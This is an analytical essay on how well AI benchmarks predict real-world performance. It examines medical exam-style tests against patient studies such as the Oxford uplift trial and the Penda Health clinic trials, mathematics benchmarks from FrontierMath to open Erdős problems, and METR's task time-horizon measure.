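The makers of office benchmarks had to invent a way to mark the work, but medicine already had licensing exams. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark for AI, takes its multiple-choice questions from these exams. A program can mark the answers instantly, and the human pass mark of about 60% makes scores easy to interpret. *MDIA* (2026), which describes an AI system for diagnosis, credits such benchmarks with making models easy to compare and with helping to show that the best ones could approach or exceed the pass mark for physicians.

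Exam questions soon became a standard way to evaluate medical AI. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a review of 142 evaluations, found that 53 used only exam questions. In most of the others, medical professionals judged the answers. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* reports that Med-PaLM 2, a specialised Google model, scored 86.5% on MedQA. Scores have since risen, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes models' results on licensing exams as nearly perfect.

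In an exam question, much of a doctor's work has already been done. Somebody has interviewed the patient, picked out the important symptoms and described them in medical language. A real patient may say only that their stomach hurts, forget to mention that the pain comes after meals, or be wrong about when it started. The doctor has to ask questions, because patients often don't know which details matter. Exam questions also don't cover whether the patient then decides to follow the advice.

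### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested these missing steps with a team based mainly at the University of Oxford. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It is an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares people working with AI to those working without it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache, which could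 be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain.

Between August and October 2024 the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group each used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, and for each one they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 responses per group.

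It also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentions one while talking to a participant | Picks the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models did much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which means a success rate below 48%. Its members chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot groups did. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

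On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this only for naming conditions. The control group did no better at deciding where to seek care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety.

### Where the conversations failed

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in about 69% when they talked to a participant. The drop from there to the participants' final answers was larger, with fewer than 34.5% of participants including a relevant condition. Even when a chatbot had mentioned one, participants left it out roughly half the time or more.

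To understand the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would normally have asked how the headache began.

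The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

The second drop occurred because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The scoring rule may exaggerate this drop, because it counted an answer as correct if any of its conditions matched, which favours longer lists. But the control group was scored by the same rule and still did better than the participants who used chatbots.

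Despite their high exam scores, the models were not very good at judging urgency and choosing a course of action, even when given the full scenario. They averaged 56.3%, so if every participant had described the symptoms perfectly and done exactly what the chatbot recommended, more than four in ten would still have chosen wrongly.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The team next checked whether 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions would have predicted these failures. It compared each model's accuracy on the pneumonia questions, for example, with the success rate of people who had used that model for the pneumonia scenario. The models scored higher than their users in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users' success rate was below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

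This is good evidence that people can do badly on a topic even when the model they use scores well on exam questions about it. It is weaker evidence about exam scores in general. Some topics had very few questions (six on tinnitus, ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage), so noise would hide a modest correlation between exam scores and people's results. With only three models, the comparison also cannot show whether people would do better with a model that scores higher on the whole exam.

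Simulated patients are another cheap way to test the models. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use plain language and act as if it had no medical knowledge, and consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. These 300 conversations went much better than those with people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

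The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario often disagreed. The simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, real people scored only two or three points higher. There was no relationship between the two groups' scores for naming conditions.

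Only one model played the patients, from one set of instructions, so a better simulator might come closer to real patients. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a benchmark built on medical dialogues, tests history-taking better because its simulated patient is designed to reveal details in response to targeted questions. But the paper acknowledges that the simulator cannot reproduce a physical examination, or a real patient's uncertainty or non-verbal behaviour. To reproduce the larger of the two drops in the Oxford study, a simulator would also have to misjudge good advice as people do.

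### Newer models without the people

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would benefit.

Several later studies test newer models on similar scenarios, but without human users. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both models recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker underrated the urgency of one. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) used invented members of the public and found that a commercial model still underrated some urgent symptoms. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol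 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases.

These tests are useful for checking the models' own judgement of urgency, which was a weakness in 2024. They don't measure whether people now describe their symptoms more fully or choose better among a chatbot's suggestions. The Oxford percentages are out of date as estimates for current chatbots, but better results on written cases don't show that the gap has closed. A German trial comes closer to the right design. *Large language models in medicine*, a review of registered trials, lists its plan to have 600 laypeople judge urgency with either ChatGPT or a symptom checker.

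### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces multiple-choice questions with conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's design. A group of 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades a model's reply by deciding which criteria the reply meets. Some criteria add points and others subtract them, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

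Grading with a rubric is a clear improvement on an exam because it can reward a model for asking about a missing detail or sending someone to hospital, and the model has to write its own answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was about a third lower and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context. An exam average would have hidden these weaknesses.

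The overall HealthBench score can hide a serious omission, because points earned on one criterion make up for points lost on another. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain offers 10 points each for telling the user to call an ambulance, explaining the possible causes, asking how long the pain has lasted and writing clearly. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 75%. ClinConsensus instead requires a reply to meet a threshold number of criteria. This is stricter, but it doesn't ensure that the reply includes the most urgent point.

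The rubrics also depend on the physicians' own judgement. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians set the points by hand, without stating why one criterion ranks above another or formally linking the points to the strength of the medical evidence. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) calls the conversations "real-world", but according to ClinConsensus a model generated most of them.

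A reply that physicians rate highly may also be hard for a patient to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits the Oxford finding that people could not pick out the best suggestions.

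A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. According to *MDIA*, answers written by physicians scored only 43.7%. A model that scores 60% has satisfied more of the rubric than the physicians did, but this does not show that it would give better care, because a short answer that settles the question may miss many criteria. *MDIA* warns that benchmark scores are no substitute for studies of patients' outcomes.

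### Evaluations with real patients

Such studies used to be rare. In a 2025 review in *JAMA*, Bedi and colleagues examined 519 evaluations of language models in health care and found that only 5% used data from real patient care.

Evaluations using large sets of patient data have since become more common. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used 1,057 conversations from an emergency department, and *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 39,375 patients. Both studies tested the models on past cases, so their answers could not affect anyone's treatment. These two examples don't give us an updated figure to compare with Bedi's percentage. In September 2026, Ferreira and Rosa's *Large language models in healthcare* still described the evidence as heterogeneous and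 evaluation methods as unstandardised.

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its recommendation.

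*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

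These are large effects for an inexpensive tool, but there are reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping, particularly the 32% fall in history-taking errors. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, it found a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, a much larger fall than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because a language model had also been checking the notes during the visits.

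Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is also a doubtful measure of quality, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% compared with 12.3%), presumably because they had got the treatment they wanted.

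### A trial that counted treatment failures

A second study at Penda used a firmer outcome: whether experts judged that a patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

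| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and only 9% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a reliable effect. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

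Clinicians' notes did improve with AI. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this result in its headline. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure. Notes are closer to patient care than exam scores are, but better notes did not reliably predict what happened to the patients.

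Part of the explanation is that treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a two-week count of treatment failures could easily miss such a benefit.

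Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and the rest not at all, and the experts thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. As in the Oxford study, good advice was often available but had less effect than it could have.

### Medical knowledge and the interface

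Medical knowledge is necessary for giving good advice, even if it isn't sufficient, so an exam can still screen out models that lack basic knowledge, such as the symptoms of gallstones. But this screening is of little use when all the leading models pass. In the Oxford study, the models already had enough knowledge of the relevant conditions that more could hardly have helped.

It is also possible that the interface causes most of the gap, and Penda's experience partly supports this. An early version of its tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically, but in its first month it reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%. Penda then sped up the responses, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The reduction rose to 12.7% in the main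 study period, although the default model was GPT-4o throughout. The margins of error overlap, so the true rise could be smaller. Agweyu and colleagues' trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain its weaker result.

Slower reasoning models did better on difficult health questions, but Penda also valued speed, and valued it more, because clinicians found it hard to act on advice that arrived after they had spoken to the patient. Ranking models by medical knowledge would therefore have been a poor way to choose one for the clinics.

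But the interface cannot explain why the Oxford models misjudged urgency when they had the whole scenario. It is also not always clear whether a failure comes from the interface or the model. If a chatbot doesn't ask when a headache started, developers could add a form that requires the answer or train the model to ask. A multiple-choice exam would not detect the problem either way.

Getting people to follow a model's advice more often would help only when the advice is right, and even trained doctors can miss its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. The researchers had not told them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but also accepted some of the wrong answers. A test of medical AI therefore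 needs to include cases in which the model is wrong and measure how often users notice.

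## Mathematics: problems with known answers and open problems

Mathematics is easy to test because each problem is complete as written and a program can mark the answer by comparing it with a key. In medicine, by contrast, a chatbot can give poor advice because the patient left out a symptom. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes mathematical problems as a proxy for many other kinds of reasoning and planning. Programs can also check whole proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof written in it only if every step follows logically.

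In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that no person had solved. Benchmark scores can be compared with these solutions, which are evidence of progress from outside the benchmarks.

### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. The first 300 problems, in Tiers 1 to 3, ranged from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, reports that AI scored 2% at first and that people expected the score to stay below 5% for years. It reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch then added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's view that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

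In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason about a problem and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the answer to a Tier 4 problem had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. A model is very unlikely to guess such a number, and a program can check it instantly.

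This format limits the benchmark to questions whose answers the writer already knows, so somebody has chosen the question and found a method that works before the model sees it. In research, a mathematician might suspect that two kinds of surface are related, decide which question about them is worth asking, and invent a new definition to answer it. FrontierMath could test only a calculation at the end of this process, such as how many surfaces of a certain kind exist. It also doesn't mark the proof, so a model gets full marks for the right number even if its argument has gaps that make it useless to other mathematicians, and no marks for a sound general argument that ends in an arithmetic error.

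### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original set |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents | 48% (23 of 48) | Original set |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the first and last scores, and an agency's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports Fable 5's. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems Epoch keeps private. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

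Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's problems while the benchmark was in use. When reviewers first rechecked a random sample, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, according to Epoch. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7.

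The errors hardly affect the overall rise, but they do affect its timing. Suppose no model could earn a point on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems. The 5% at launch would then amount to only about 8% of the sound problems, but the 48% in May 2026 would amount to between 74% and 79%. Much of the apparent jump between May and June could therefore come from the corrections. (The May score also came from a system with no limit on how much computing it used, whereas Epoch's usual procedure has one.)

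OpenAI's access to the benchmark raises a separate doubt. An early result for its o3 model became controversial after it emerged that the company had access to nearly all the problems and solutions (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch held back 50 problems for independent testing. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but this is unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores, because Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% without such access.

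### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Some became central to fields, while others attracted almost no attention. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from these for their interest and difficulty. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

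The AI receives each conjecture as a statement in Lean and has to prove or disprove it. It works alone for up to 72 hours with a budget of $300, a library of 476,000 papers and no internet access. A checker then confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement, without extra assumptions.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no, because the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if *n* is large enough.

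Repeated attempts suggest that Astra's two successes out of 68 were not luck. It solved one of the two problems it had originally solved in all six attempts and the other in all four. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts in total. Its results on this set are therefore fairly consistent, but it can solve very few of the problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

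### Why one model scored 97.6% and 3%

The way the problems were selected biases both scores as measures of mathematical ability. Tier 4 includes only problems that an expert could solve and whose answers a program can check. The Erdős set excludes every problem that people had already solved, so human mathematicians would have scored zero on it in August 2026. That zero would be an absurd measure of human ability, and Astra's 3% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

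The Erdős set also excludes problems that AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that AI had solved three to five of similar quality by August 2026. If four of these were added to the set and counted as solved, the score would rise from 3% to about 8%. (This would mix different models and budgets, so it only illustrates the effect of selection, which ARC-AGI's makers also produced by removing puzzles that machines could solve.)

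A combined score would not help, because it would depend on how many problems came from each set. Tier 4 measures only how often a model correctly answers hard problems that experts have already solved, and the Erdős set measures only how often spending $300 produces a checked solution to an important open problem.

The second question also involves more than mathematics, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long a Lean proof can be. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, in an 18-page paper. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. The 3% could therefore understate how often Astra finds a correct argument.

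### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set out to test AI on ten questions from their own research that they had solved but not yet posted online. They released the questions in *First Proof* (2026), encrypted the answers and gave everyone a week to attempt the problems. The paper acknowledges that this tests only the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already clear.

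The organisers did not grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that it ran an internal model on all ten problems. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct, but it had lost confidence in another. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI staff sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models.

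The organisers ran the systems themselves for a second batch of ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built harnesses. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, and judged novelty, explanation and citations as well as correctness. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

These problems are probably closer to a mathematician's ordinary work than either of Epoch's sets, because nobody chose them for having a numerical answer or because others had failed to solve them. But the organisers did choose problems with short proofs, and there are only ten. A 95% confidence interval around seven out of ten runs from roughly 40% to 89%. The score of seven also combines the best results of four systems, so someone using only one of them should expect a lower success rate.

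### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it had expanded these tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

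If each group solved one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate would be about 9%. This is a rough estimate because some results are partial and, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published those it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the 4,000 were mostly famous questions or minor ones.

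OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. These 17 make up 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because experts had not yet examined most of the manuscripts.

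By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Another complication is that the accompanying paper may not match the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with a Lean proof and a paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does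 solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the paper doesn't explain the proof that Lean checked.

Many of the October manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A result can still be useful before anyone understands it. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his own work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it.

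### Whether the benchmarks predicted these results

FrontierMath gave useful warning that AI would start solving open problems. Early in 2026, when it introduced a separate set of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted that AI was solving problems meant only for top experts and said that AI would probably soon solve some that no human had solved. The unit distance result followed in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, ten results from OpenAI in August and the manuscripts in October. Anyone who had dismissed the benchmark because its problems had known answers would have been less prepared for these results.

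Low scores were informative too. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom had missed. GPT-5's score on FrontierMath at the time was just under 25%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which was a reason to doubt the announcement but didn't prove it wrong.

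The benchmark was much less useful for predicting how many open problems a model would solve. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and zero on the Erdős set. Tier 4 also could not measure much of the progress after Astra, because scores were already close to the maximum. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems (25%), many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The figure in the official run two months earlier was 3%. The 25% includes work by anyone, at any cost, so it is not a score for the newer model, but it shows that 3% was a poor guide to what AI would achieve by the end of October.

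FrontierMath scores also did not indicate that the proofs would be so hard to read, because the benchmark did not require proofs that others could use. Moreover, this is a single episode, and any difficult test on which scores rose during the same year would look like a good predictor of the breakthroughs that followed. The record therefore supports treating FrontierMath as an early warning, but it does not show that its particular problems were the right ones.

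### Open problems as benchmarks

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and a solution may be valuable in itself. The results for an official set of problems, such as Epoch's, also include failures. Companies usually announce only successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from their announcements.

But a problem is sometimes listed as "open" only because the list's editor does not know the answer, as happened in October 2025. A new solution can also rely heavily on existing work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that solving one of their problems does not guarantee originality either, since a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method.

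The Erdős set has only 68 conjectures, so settling one changes a score by about 1.5 percentage points. Three of them give different answers to the question of how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Proving any one of the three would disprove the other two, so a single proof could add more to a score than everything Astra solved in the official run.

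Every method of checking answers takes a lot of work or limits which problems the organisers can use. First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 submissions and would need them again for every new system. Lean makes the final check easy, but the AI has to formalise its proof, and many areas of mathematics lack the definitions it would need. Epoch's other set of open problems asks for objects that a program can test, such as a graph with a certain property, but most open questions in mathematics don't have answers of this kind. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that set have no solution of the required form.

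The problems also differ greatly in importance. Bloom had criticised using his whole website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques. His selection of 68 addresses much of this criticism, but it reflects one mathematician's taste, and seven of the problems concern a favourite topic of his, Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). The selection also leaves out the work of finding good questions, which Litt says is often harder than proving the answers.

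The set gets smaller as people and AI systems solve its problems. Epoch plans to compare future models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. For a model trained after October 2026, that would leave at most 51 of the 68 problems, and Astra's score on those would be zero.

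## Task time horizons: how the choice of tasks and units shapes a trend

A saturated benchmark, as FrontierMath's hardest tier now is, can no longer show progress. METR designed a measure with no maximum, the *time horizon*, so that a model from 2019 and a current one can be compared on the same scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons are given in hours instead of percentage points, but they still depend on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and how it scored the results.

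### From a set of tasks to a number of hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Collect tasks. The original set had 170, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.
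2. Time skilled people on them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length.)
3. Run each model about eight times on each task and count its successes.
4. Fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*),

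where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even.

Suppose an old model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the tasks get 16 times longer. Each doubling of length therefore halves the odds. Now suppose a new model has twice the old one's odds at every length.

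| Task length | Old model's success | New model's success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

The old model's horizon is one hour and the new model's is two. Using this method, Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The leading models' horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

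One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many readers overstate the precision of these time-horizon measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

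### Why hours seemed better than percentage points

A percentage point on a benchmark does not represent a fixed amount of improvement in ability. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 tasks are about equally hard, and only five are somewhat harder. A model that becomes good enough for the 60 gains 60 points, while a later improvement of the same size gains five. On a chart, progress appears to surge and then stall only because the test has more tasks at one level of difficulty than at the next. The scores may still rank the models correctly, but they cannot show that progress has slowed or that a model scoring 50% is halfway to any particular level of ability.

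Averaging many tests may not cancel out their distortions, because the distortions may not be independent. Benchmark makers all tend to choose tasks slightly too hard for current models.

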